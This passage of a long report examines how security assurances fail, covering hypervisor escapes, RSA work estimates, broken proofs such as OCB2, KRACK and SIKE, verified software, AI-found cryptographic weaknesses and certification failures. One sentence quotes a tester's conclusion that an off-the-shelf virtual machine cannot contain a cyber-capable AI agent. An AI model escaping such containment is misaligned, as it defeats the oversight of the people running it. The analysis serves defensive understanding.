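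| VMware flaws (2025) | ESXi 7.0 and 8.0, Workstation 17, Fusion 13 | Unclear; apparently over a year | Administrator rights in the guest | Yes |
| Januscape (2026) | Linux from 2.6.36 onwards | Almost 16 years | Administrator rights in the guest; nesting | None |
| Zapscape (2026) | Linux code from July 2020 to July 2026 | About 6 years | Control of the guest's kernel; nesting; a special configuration on Intel | None |
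| PwnEscape (2026) | Linux networking code on the host | Unclear | Ability to run code in a guest and send crafted packets | None |
| KVM flaw (November 2026) | Linux with the faulty 2022 fix | Just under 4 years | Administrator rights in the guest; AMD host with nesting | None |

Most of these attacks started from a guest that the attacker controlled, which is what cloud hypervisors are designed to handle. Claims that such guests could not reach the host were therefore false within their scope. The attacks relied on memory errors and on values that change after a check, which programmers have known about for decades, so a new kind of attack does not explain the failures. The main exceptions concern scope. Red Hat's preview label was a fair warning about nesting, and PwnEscape did not break Firecracker's own barrier, although Vercel's customers depended on the whole service to keep them apart.

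Turning nesting off would have prevented four of the seven escapes in the table. Many cloud providers avoided the November flaw because they had never enabled nesting on their AMD hosts.

### What a $250,000 prize shows

Google's reward programme for KVM, kvmCTF, gives researchers a guest on a dedicated server and pays them for attacking the host through a previously unknown KVM flaw. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that Google planned a top reward of $99,999. When the programme launched in June 2024, it offered $250,000 for a full escape, $50,000 for reading any part of the host's memory and $20,000 for disrupting the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google paid the top reward for Januscape.

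The price is some evidence that escapes are hard to find. A competition in May 2026 is further evidence, because even specialists who prepare for such an event cannot count on success. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* records a $200,000 award for an attack on VMware's ESX hypervisor, but Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reports that another team's attempt on ESXi failed in the time allowed.

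But the size of a reward depends on both how much damage a flaw could do and how rare it is. In 2025, Google also paid more than one researcher $250,000 for a complete escape from its Chrome browser's sandbox, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. An unclaimed prize would be ambiguous too, because someone who finds an escape may sell it elsewhere or keep it secret.

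A claimed prize is more informative because it shows that at least one person found the work worth doing with $250,000 on offer. Many governments and some criminal groups could easily afford that sum. They would also get more for their money than the forger of an Estonian identity card, who had to pay again for every card, because one KVM flaw works on every suitably configured host until that host's operator installs the fix.

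Attackers may also have cheaper options than a flaw in KVM itself. Google's prize covers only KVM, so neither VENOM nor PwnEscape would have qualified. Vercel obtained PwnEscape through a contest that paid at most $50,000 per report. Yibelo said the main reasoning tool in that research was an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while people directed the investigation and checked its results. In July, Krell had predicted that AI-assisted analysis would uncover more 10- and 15-year-old bugs over the following 12 to 18 months. The bugs found later in 2026 fit the general idea that neglected code holds more flaws, though the two whose age is known were less than 10 years old.

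### Are escapes rare enough?

In defence of cloud computing, publicly known escapes are few compared with the number of virtual machines in use. Of the seven in the table, only the VMware flaws have known victims. Large providers can repair their hosts quickly, sometimes before the public learns of a flaw. For most businesses, a stolen password or a badly configured server is probably a greater danger than a stranger escaping from a neighbouring virtual machine.

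However, victims may never notice an attack, as with copied keys. The Hacker News reported that there was no guidance for detecting past attempts to exploit the November flaw.

Dividing the number of escapes by the number of machines is also misleading. A million hosts running the same version of KVM are not a million independent tests, because one flaw can affect them all. Almost every guest runs ordinary software that never tries to escape, so the low rate per machine mostly reflects how seldom a skilled attacker makes the attempt. That rate can reassure a customer worried about sharing a server with such an attacker, but it is much less useful to someone who plans to put a capable attacker inside a virtual machine and needs to know whether the machine will contain it. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from such an experiment that an off-the-shelf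 virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent".

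## Do proofs and numerical estimates hold up better?

Google called KVM "robust" without saying how many escapes would make that description wrong. Cryptographers often make more exact claims. They estimate how many years an attack would take, or prove that nobody can break a system without solving a mathematical problem that experts consider too hard. Some programmers prove that their software meets its specification. We can compare claims like these with what happened later.

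### Forty quadrillion years

RSA, the method behind the keys on Taiwan's and Estonia's identity cards, reached the general public in August 1977, when Martin Gardner explained it in a Scientific American column, *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years*. RSA's inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, offered $100 through the column to the first person to decode a message. The obvious way to do so was to split a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, into its two prime factors. Gardner reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about this size would take some 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10¹⁶). The inventors could not prove that no faster method existed, but they considered the possibility of one "extremely remote".

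Volunteers working together over the internet factored the number in April 1994. The message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

Some later accounts, such as Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, apply the estimate of 40 quadrillion years to the challenge number. In Gardner's column, the estimate is for a slightly smaller number, the 125- or 126-digit product of two 63-digit primes. The volunteers therefore solved a harder problem than the one Rivest had estimated, so his error was a little larger than it usually appears.

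Gardner wrote that the estimate was for "the fastest of today's computers". But Atkins, Graff and colleagues, who organised the 1994 effort, report in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* that Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and find the remainder after dividing the product by a third number, all in one nanosecond. They rated this imaginary machine at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second) and thought that engineers in 1994 might just be able to build one.

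In 40 quadrillion years, such a machine could do about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. Rivest did not recall how he had estimated the time. Atkins and colleagues suggest that he used Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest factoring method with a published analysis at the time. The method takes about 2√p steps, of two multiplications each, to find a prime factor p. For a 63-digit prime, that comes to at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications, a tenth of the number implied by Rivest's estimate, so he may have miscounted the zeros.

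The volunteers used a newer method, the quadratic sieve, and needed roughly 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years. A mips-year is the work done in a year by a computer that runs a million instructions per second. Rivest's imaginary machine could have done the whole job in less than a day, so the estimate for that machine was too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. The slip with the zeros may explain a factor of ten, and better algorithms explain the rest.

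More and faster computers explain none of the error. About 600 people contributed more than 1,600 machines, with help from several parallel supercomputers, and the main stage took almost 220 days. By the same rough measure, all this equipment had several hundred times less power than the one computer Rivest had assumed. The extra computers did make the job feasible, since a one-mips computer, respectable for 1977, would have needed about 5,000 years even with the volunteers' algorithm.

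A much better estimate was available within a year. In their 1978 paper, RSA's inventors wrote that a newer algorithm would take about exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) operations to factor a number n. That comes to roughly a decade for a 125-digit number on Rivest's machine, but Atkins and colleagues warn against taking the formula at face value because it leaves out a term of unknown size. It works better for comparing the times for two numbers of similar length, as the middle rows of this table show.

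| Number to factor | Basis of the estimate | Estimated work | Actual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 digits | Apparently the rho method | 40 quadrillion years on Rivest's machine | Under a day on the same machine, for 129 digits, with the quadratic sieve |
| 120 digits | Quadratic sieve, scaled up from 116 digits | 950 mips-years | 825 mips-years |
| 129 digits | Quadratic sieve, scaled up from 120 digits | 4,200 mips-years | 4,000–6,000 mips-years |
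| 155 digits (512 bits) | Quadratic sieve, scaled up from 129 digits | 500,000 to 1 million mips-years | About 8,000 mips-years in 1999, with the number field sieve |

The estimates were accurate when the method stayed the same and the numbers were close in size, but they failed when someone found a better method. Atkins and colleagues had anticipated this for 512-bit numbers. They named the number field sieve as a likely improvement and advised against any firm prediction.

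Algorithms have kept improving. In 2019 a team set a record by factoring RSA-240, a 240-digit number, and solved a related problem of the same size. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) relays a comparison with an earlier record for a smaller version of the related problem. On the older machines used for that record, the main stage of the 2019 calculation would have taken 25% less time, even though the problem was larger.

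Rivest's estimate was far too high, as were the official price of breaking Estonia's identity cards and the expected cost of listening to a memory bus. Cases that became famous because someone broke the system tend to involve overestimates, so these do not prove that every such estimate is too high. They do show that an estimate of how difficult an attack is describes only the best attack its author knows about.

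### What a security proof shows

A security proof is meant to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The author defines what an attacker can do and what counts as a break, then shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to another problem, such as breaking a well-studied cipher. If that problem is infeasible to solve, the attack is infeasible too.

The conclusion of a security proof is conditional, so a system proved secure can still fail if the proof contains a mistake, if real attackers can do something the model leaves out, or if the problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy. A proof about an algorithm also gives little assurance about a particular product that uses it, such as a chip that leaks its key through radiation.

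### OCB2: a mistake in the proof

OCB2 is a method for encrypting messages so that outsiders can neither read them nor forge new ones. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that it was secure as long as the underlying cipher was. It became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu write in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018) that people widely believed it was secure because of such proofs.

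In 2018, "Cryptanalysis of OCB2" showed that an attacker who saw one suitable encrypted message could forge another. Rogaway had built OCB2 from a component that was secure only when used according to a certain rule. He had stated the rule himself, but OCB2 sometimes broke it. The proof was therefore wrong, although the underlying block cipher and the definition of security were fine. The assurance was false within its scope, and the error came to light 14 years after publication.

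The proof put a forger's chance of success at no more than roughly σ²/2¹²⁸, where σ is the number of 16-byte blocks processed. For a billion blocks, that is about one in 10²⁰. The proof was wrong, and the real chance was 100%. A calculated probability isn't reliable if the argument behind it is wrong.

Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading the proof for educational purposes. When they found a small gap, they assumed that OCB2 was sound and tried to repair the proof. About two weeks after they published the forgeries, one researcher showed that attackers could also learn something about the encrypted messages, and three days later another announced a way to recover the messages in full. The related designs OCB1 and OCB3 were unaffected. A minor change would make OCB2 provably secure, but the repaired version would not work with existing products, and the standards body advised people to stop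 using OCB2.

### KRACK: a gap in the model

The WPA2 protocol protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had published proofs in 2005 that this handshake was secure, and others had proved the encryption secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists both results and notes that in over a decade nobody had found an attack on the handshake apart from guessing passwords.

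Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then showed that someone within radio range could read traffic that WPA2 was supposed to protect. The flaw was in how the handshake and the encryption worked together. The encryption was secure only if a device never used the same counter value twice with the same key. The handshake proof showed that the key stayed secret but did not model a device installing the key a second time, which reset the counter. Both theorems could remain true, because the attackers never learned the negotiated key.

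The researchers' attack, KRACK, therefore fell outside the scope of the proofs, but the broader promise that WPA2 protects Wi-Fi traffic was false. The flaw was in the standard, so even devices that followed it correctly were vulnerable. Some Android and Linux devices fared worse because they followed the standard's seemingly sensible suggestion to clear the key from memory after installing it. When they installed the key again, they used one made entirely of zeros.

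Repairs made without a proof also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 the same researchers bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks and used it to prove that certain later countermeasures were sufficient. The 2005 work, which they describe as "proof sketches", had covered only the core of a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

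### SIKE: a false assumption

SIKE was a method for agreeing on an encryption key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and proved that breaking it would require solving a problem about secret maps between elliptic curves. They sized the smallest version so that an attack would take about as much work as searching for a 128-bit key, which is far beyond any computer.

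On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and larger versions within a day.

SIKE failed because the problem it relied on was easy, not because the proof contained an error or the model left out something the attack needed. To let two people arrive at the same key, SIKE published some extra information about the secret maps, which its designers had assumed would not help an attacker. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to show that it did. The theorem had been public for 25 years, but nobody had publicly connected it with SIKE, so "overtaken" is the fairest description of this failure. The latency was 11 years, counted from 2011, when researchers proposed the underlying method.

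NIST deserves some credit for keeping SIKE as an alternate candidate for further study rather than standardising it. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they added a safeguard that OCB2 lacked by combining SIKE with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

### Bugs in verified software

Programmers can also prove things about software itself. In formal verification, they write a specification of what the program must do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the code meets it. This checking avoids some of the problems of OCB2's proof.

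In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, they read the code and specifications, simulated network and disk failures, and checked whether bugs in one system also appeared in the others. They reported their findings to the developers.

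They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer", which connects the verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | Developers assumed, for example, that messages would arrive whole or that a crash could not interrupt writing to disk |
| Specification | 2 | The requirements were too weak, so faulty code could pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | Tools could report success when checking had failed, or did not run at all |

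None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers caution against comparing the overall counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, they looked for protocol bugs in the verified systems for eight months and found none, which is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it.

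Most of the bugs were in the shim layer, a few hundred lines of unverified code around the verified program. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang, and one of the nine also let a client insert extra commands into a request. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs. But one of Verdi's crashes occurred in code generated from a verified program. The code ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory limits.

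The specification bugs are more worrying for anyone who relies on a proof without reading it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to turn off its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to guarantee this protection, but many users would have expected it to. A post on a cryptography blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), makes a similar point about computer-checked proofs of attacks, where the result depends heavily on the wording of the theorem and checking that wording often takes a human expert.

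A still worse bug let IronFleet's tools report that any code was correct, even code containing a plainly false statement, if the program that searched for proofs crashed. Fonseca and colleagues note that the reliability of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

The study attributes the good record of the verified parts to redundancy. A bug survives in verified code only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the checking tool contains another mistake that hides it. Unverified code lacks this second check. An earlier study of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, also found that verification reduced bugs without eliminating them. It found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler.

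### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is the best-known attempt to verify software whose main job is isolation. It is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls what each can reach. It can also serve as the basis for a hypervisor. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein and Gernot Heiser finished a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code followed their specification. This rules out whole classes of error, including the memory errors behind many of the hypervisor escapes. The team had found 16 defects by testing and using the kernel. The work on the proof uncovered another 144 in the C code.

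By 2013 researchers had extended the proofs to show that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. For some processors, they had also shown that the machine code matched the C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

The proofs exclude several things:

- **Hardware:** the processor must behave as its manual describes, and devices that can write directly to memory need separate controls.
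- **Some low-level code:** the original proof took on trust the start-up code and about 600 lines written in assembly language.
- **Timing:** one program may still learn something about another from how long operations take.
- **Other versions:** a proof for one type of processor and one set of features does not carry over to the rest, and the original proof covered only a single processor core.

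The hardware assumption failed in January 2018, when researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read a kernel's memory on many processors. seL4's developers had to add a defence for affected chips. The theorem was still true, but its assumptions about hardware did not hold on those chips. The developers have also fixed ordinary bugs in versions and features without complete proofs.

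Within those limits, seL4's record is much better than that of the hypervisors in the previous section. Nobody is publicly known to have broken a proved property on hardware that met the assumptions. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter around seL4. Professional hackers were given full control of one virtual machine on board and could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. This test is closer to the problem of containing a capable attacker than a count of how rarely ordinary cloud customers escape, though it involved only one team with limited time.

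This record required a small kernel and a lot of work. The original project took about 20 person-years for a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, whereas Linux has tens of millions. seL4 also does much less than Linux, so a complete system needs separate drivers, file systems and network software. If that software is unverified and fails, seL4 can limit the damage, but only if the designers gave each part no more access than it needed.

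### Weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Researchers have begun using AI models to test the assumptions behind cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found using the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The researchers also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

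A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that each had found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have existed as long as the affected methods. The companies wrote that the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles.

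Anthropic and OpenAI reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. They did not name the affected algorithms or describe how an attack would work or what resources it would require, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot yet calculate the latency or tell which published estimates were wrong. The companies' plans are the clearest public sign of how seriously they take the problem. They had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

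## Why did qualified evaluators miss the flaws?

A testing laboratory cannot be blamed for missing a mathematical flaw that the whole field of cryptography had missed, but many failures of certified products are harder to excuse. California's review teams, for example, took only about six weeks to break voting systems that had passed certification.

There are six common explanations. Evaluators may have examined too little of the product, or only one version of it. The attack may have been new. Many approvals may have relied on a single examination of a shared part. The tests may have shown that a function worked without showing that nobody could misuse it. The vendor was paying the laboratory and wanted the product to pass.

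### A former evaluator's list

Patel also offers a taxonomy of what goes wrong in Common Criteria evaluations. Its nine classes follow the order in which an evaluation proceeds.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| E1. Scope | The boundary takes in parts the vendor has no evidence for, or leaves out parts that customers rely on |
| E2. Conformance | The product lacks something that its Protection Profile requires |
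| E3. Requirements | The product does not behave as its Security Target says |
| E4. Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| E5. Cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about libraries and chips that other companies built |
| E6. Functional tests | Testing is thinnest where the product makes it difficult |
| E7. Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack |
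| E8. Guidance | The instructions do not lead administrators to the certified configuration |
| E9. Later changes | The product and its settings change, but the certificate stays the same |

Patel drew on the standard and its testing manual, published evaluation documents, earlier research and personal experience. This is one evaluator's view, from one laboratory under the American scheme, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure happens. Several of the classes mostly cause delay and expense. Vulnerability analysis, the class most relevant to missed flaws, is the furthest from Patel's own work.

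Patel's selection rule also helps explain why seven of the nine classes trace back to vendors' decisions. Patel meant to include a failure only if the vendor could have prevented it before the evaluation began, which would leave out most mistakes by laboratories.

### What lay outside the evaluation

The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard their keys, was the first product to reach the highest FIPS 140 level. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the banking software that controlled how people could use the keys. A flaw in the banking software let an attacker extract keys without defeating any of the physical defences. According to *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria), most of IBM's customers had not known the limits of what the certificate covered.

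A narrow evaluation scope also explains the failures of the Minerva chip, whose FIPS certificate excluded timing attacks, and of the enclaves that physical attackers broke. It does not explain TPM-Fail or EUCLEAK, because the secrecy of the key was the main property evaluators had to check.

The second explanation is that evaluators examine one version in one configuration. The Ware Report, written for the US Department of Defense in 1970, proposed certifying a system's design, then each installation, and recertifying periodically. Murdoch and colleagues point out that Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify only the design. An inspection of the installed system might have revealed that Maryland's election server was networked. It might also have caught the flaw in the Taiwanese identity cards, if their software did omit the required tests.

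But this explains only failures that arose after the evaluation or outside the laboratory. Infineon's elliptic-curve library was already leaking when evaluators approved it.

### Was the attack new?

Foreshadow and the attack on SIKE were new enough that no evaluator could reasonably have been expected to anticipate them. This is true of few other cases. Most of the hypervisor escapes, for example, relied on familiar kinds of error.

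Patel treats ROCA as sophisticated new cryptanalysis that got past the evaluation, even though the evaluators had claimed high resistance to attack. This seems too generous to the evaluators, because researchers had already used the same mathematics against Taiwan's cards. Only its application to Infineon's keys was new, and evaluators at the highest grades are supposed to look for such applications.

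Evaluators can also miss a known attack because the test criteria do not cover it. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of American standards for high-security locks, which specified how long a lock should resist picking but omitted "bumping", another technique that opened most such locks. In effect, the vendors had written the standards to cover threats they could handle.

For the vulnerability analysis in evaluations based on Protection Profiles, evaluators mainly search public sources for known flaws, then test the product for whatever they find. If they do not know that a product contains an outdated library, they cannot look up that library's flaws. Patel notes that the method prescribes no step for finding an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. This explains missed flaws well in products certified against weak attackers,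 but less convincingly in smartcards, which laboratories attack with lasers and electron microscopes.

### Eighty approvals of the same code

Infineon's chips and code passed about 80 evaluations, none of which found the EUCLEAK flaw. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. So either the chance per evaluation was much lower than 10%, or the evaluations were not independent.

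Both explanations are plausible. Evaluators often reuse earlier work on a chip, so the number of certificates is a poor guide to how many people examined the code. Patel adds that vendors usually build less of a product's cryptography than of any other part, so the company making the security claim may be unable to check it.

Sharing a component explains why a flaw spreads so widely and lasts so long. It does not explain why the first evaluators missed it.

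### Testing for things that must not happen

The flawed keys on Estonia's identity cards worked for logging in and signing, so they would have passed a functional test. But to rule out misuse, evaluators have to show that no attack can succeed, and they cannot try every attack.

Patel explains why it is hard to test whether a product blocks a forbidden action. Evaluators have to attempt the action, which sometimes requires a specially modified version of the product, and then check that the product refused it for the right reason. If the connection is encrypted, the record may show only that the device closed it.

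Evaluators also tend to test requirements one at a time, so they can miss problems that arise when two features interact, as happened in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. Coverage is uneven too, and the certificate does not show which parts received less testing. Patel found it routine to test a device that answers connections but much harder to test one that starts them.

This explanation fits more cases than any of the other five, including ROCA, the voting machines and the hypervisors. But it would fit almost any missed flaw, so it cannot excuse a particular evaluator. It is a reason to expect even good evaluators to miss something.

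### The PIN-entry devices

The argument about payment draws heavily on a 2008 study of the devices on which British shoppers typed their card PINs. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, reported that two of the most popular models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, did not adequately protect PINs and card details. British banks had chosen cards that exchanged this information with the device unencrypted, and the devices' tamper protection left the connection exposed.

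According to Anderson and Fuloria, the Protection Profile required that tampering with a single device cost at least $25,000. The researchers' basic tool was a paper clip, and the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds. Murdoch and colleagues write that criminals were already carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico model, which makes this an exploited breach. The assurance was false within its scope, because the profile explicitly required protection against devices that record PINs.

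Visa had approved both models. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico model as "Common Criteria evaluated". After the researchers reported the flaws, APACS refused to withdraw its approval, name the evaluation laboratory or release its report. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. Visa and Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions.

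GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, did not know about the Ingenico device. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. Few shoppers or shopkeepers would have noticed the difference between "evaluated" and "certified".

### Does it matter who pays?

A vendor that chooses and pays its own laboratory has a reason to pick a lenient one. Government review and the threat of losing a licence are supposed to prevent this. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they reported that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. In the Ingenico case the laboratory's name was secret, so it had even less to fear from doing a poor evaluation.

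Anderson and Fuloria add that security suffers when one party guards a system and another bears the losses when it fails. British banks could tell a fraud victim that the correct PIN had been used, so the customer must have been careless. This gave the banks less reason to buy better equipment. Anderson and Fuloria note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the new cards arrived, though fraud can rise for many reasons.

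Vendor payment cannot fully explain the missed flaws. No vendor was paying the cryptographers who overlooked the mistake in OCB2's proof for 14 years, and Januscape remained for almost 16 years in code that anyone could read. The voting machines are better evidence for the incentive argument, because vendors paid for the original tests and teams working for the states then found serious flaws within weeks. But the states also told their teams to attack the machines, which the original laboratories had barely tried, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the different task.

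Government evaluation also has drawbacks. Under the Orange Book, the American standard that came before Common Criteria, government engineers often took two to three years to evaluate a product, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. The Cambridge researchers proposed keeping commercial laboratories but offering a reward of $10,000 for every flaw found in a product certified at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification authorities would pay the rewards, so they would lose money when laboratories were careless.

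### The defence of certification

Outsiders hear about the flaws that evaluators miss but rarely about those they catch. Patel describes typical discoveries during testing, such as a device that silently accepts an outdated protocol or one that accepts a digital certificate it should reject. The vendor then has to fix the product or withdraw the claim. If the list of a product's components is honest, the search for known vulnerabilities also reliably catches flaws inherited from old libraries. Without certification, some of these products would presumably have gone on sale unchanged.

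Certificates covered only resistance to an assumed attacker. This is a good defence for a firewall certified against a basic attacker, but a weak one for Infineon's chips, which were certified as resistant to attackers with high attack potential.

Vendors often leave the limits of a certification out of their advertising. Oracle promoted its certified database products as "unbreakable", and Anderson and Fuloria report that researchers soon found several vulnerabilities in them. Senior Oracle staff still considered the campaign a huge success for sales.

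The benefit of certification is hard to measure because the reports of what evaluators caught are confidential. The seL4 team published how many defects it had found by testing and by proof. If evaluation laboratories published similar totals, without naming products, outsiders could judge how much certification helps.

### Telling a poor evaluation from an impossible task

The most direct test would be to plant known flaws in products and send them to several laboratories without warning. If some laboratories found most of the flaws and others found few, the weaker laboratories would be at fault. If all of them missed the same flaws, the method or the time allowed would be the more likely cause. The experiment could also test the incentive argument if the buyer paid some of the laboratories.

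A second team can also examine a product that has already passed, with the same documents and amount of time. The overlap between the two teams' lists of flaws helps estimate how many both missed. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 are on both lists, they have found 30 between them. A simple estimate puts the total at 40, so 10 would remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Ohio's review of voting systems, soon after California's, was close to such a test.

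After a breach, the laboratory's technical report would often show whether the evaluators did poor work or were limited by what anyone knew at the time. In the EUCLEAK case, the report should show whether they checked the size of the random mask meant to hide the secret number. The evaluation was poor if they never checked it, but not if they checked it and made a reasonable estimate that later proved wrong.

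On the public evidence, the voting machines were poorly evaluated, but poor evaluation does not explain why evaluators failed to foresee the attack on SIKE. The evaluations that missed ROCA and EUCLEAK seem more likely to have been poor, but outsiders cannot be sure while the reports remain secret.

### How Europe handles flaws found later

Since February 2025 the European Union has had its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC. Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, explained the change in *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*. Under the previous European arrangement, a certificate showed only that a product was secure when it was certified, and ROCA had made governments worry about what happened afterwards.

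The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) makes the holder of a certificate responsible for following up reports of possible flaws. The holder must analyse the effect of each one, taking into account the attack-resistance grade on the certificate. If the flaw affects products built on top, the holder must also warn the companies that certified those products. What happens next depends on the analysis:

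- If only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit the flaw, the certificate stands and the holder keeps watching the flaw.
- If the assumed attacker could exploit it and a fix is possible, the holder proposes one and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If no fix is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, and a national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. During a suspension, the holder must tell buyers about it and stop advertising the product as certified. National authorities must also check at least 4% of certificates every year, chosen by risk. At that minimum, they would check about a fifth of certificates over a normal five-year life.

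*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* tightened the scheme in December 2025. A change that fixes an exploitable flaw now counts as a major change and should lead to a new evaluation. This guards against failed repairs like Diebold's, though it may delay the certification of good ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, must also publish each product's Security Target, so buyers can more easily see what the evaluation left out.

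These rules deal fairly well with outdated certificates and flaws in shared components. They do less about incentives, because the company with the most to lose is the first to judge how serious a flaw is. Apart from the yearly checks, they also mostly depend on someone else finding the flaw.

Withdrawing a certificate is especially awkward for identity documents. Eurosmart calculates that the software in a passport may need to stay secure for 14 years after certification. Its paper *Managing the risk for chip-based documents*, written while EUCC was still a draft, warned that withdrawing a certificate could make millions of documents legally unusable overnight. Eurosmart asked for laws that would let governments keep using documents already issued if they managed the risk. It represents companies that would benefit from this exception, but the problem is real, since not every card can be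 repaired remotely as Estonia's were.

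## How often, and how soon, do assured systems fail?

Most of Europe's new rules apply only after somebody reports a flaw. Buyers would like to know beforehand how likely a certified product is to fail, and how many years may pass before anyone notices. They can't learn either from a list of famous breaches, because it includes only systems that failed.

### Why famous breaches give no rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of assured systems, which a list of breaches doesn't include. Twenty breaches would mean a rate of 20% among 100 assured systems and 0.2% among 10,000.

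The numerator, the number of known failures, is unreliable too. Researchers tend to pick targets that will make news if broken, and they seldom publish attacks that did not work. Roche gave up on the Infineon chips for a while in 2023. If the work had ended there, the chips might still be counted as unbroken.

A clean record can also mean that nobody capable of finding a flaw has looked for one. KVM's older memory code had a clean record for almost 16 years while it contained the Januscape flaw. Counting every unexamined system as sound therefore makes failure look rarer than it is. Choosing cases for their fame has the opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

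### Counting certified products

A better way to measure failure rates is to start with a complete list of certified products and search for known flaws in each. Patel recommends this kind of study but gives no frequencies. Janovsky and colleagues did one in sec-certs, using the official list of Common Criteria certificates.

| Certificates | Total | With at least one known vulnerability | Share |
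|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,631 | 88 | 5.4% |
| Archived | 3,725 | 274 | 7.4% |
| Together | 5,356 | 362 | 6.8% |

The researchers took the vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, which links each one to standard records of the affected products. Their program compared the title of every certificate with these records. It accepted a match only if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. It then assigned the certificate every vulnerability linked to that record.

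Two of the researchers checked the program by independently reviewing its matches for 100 certificates, then settling their disagreements. They judged 89% of the matches correct. This figure is the program's precision, which doesn't measure how many matches it missed.

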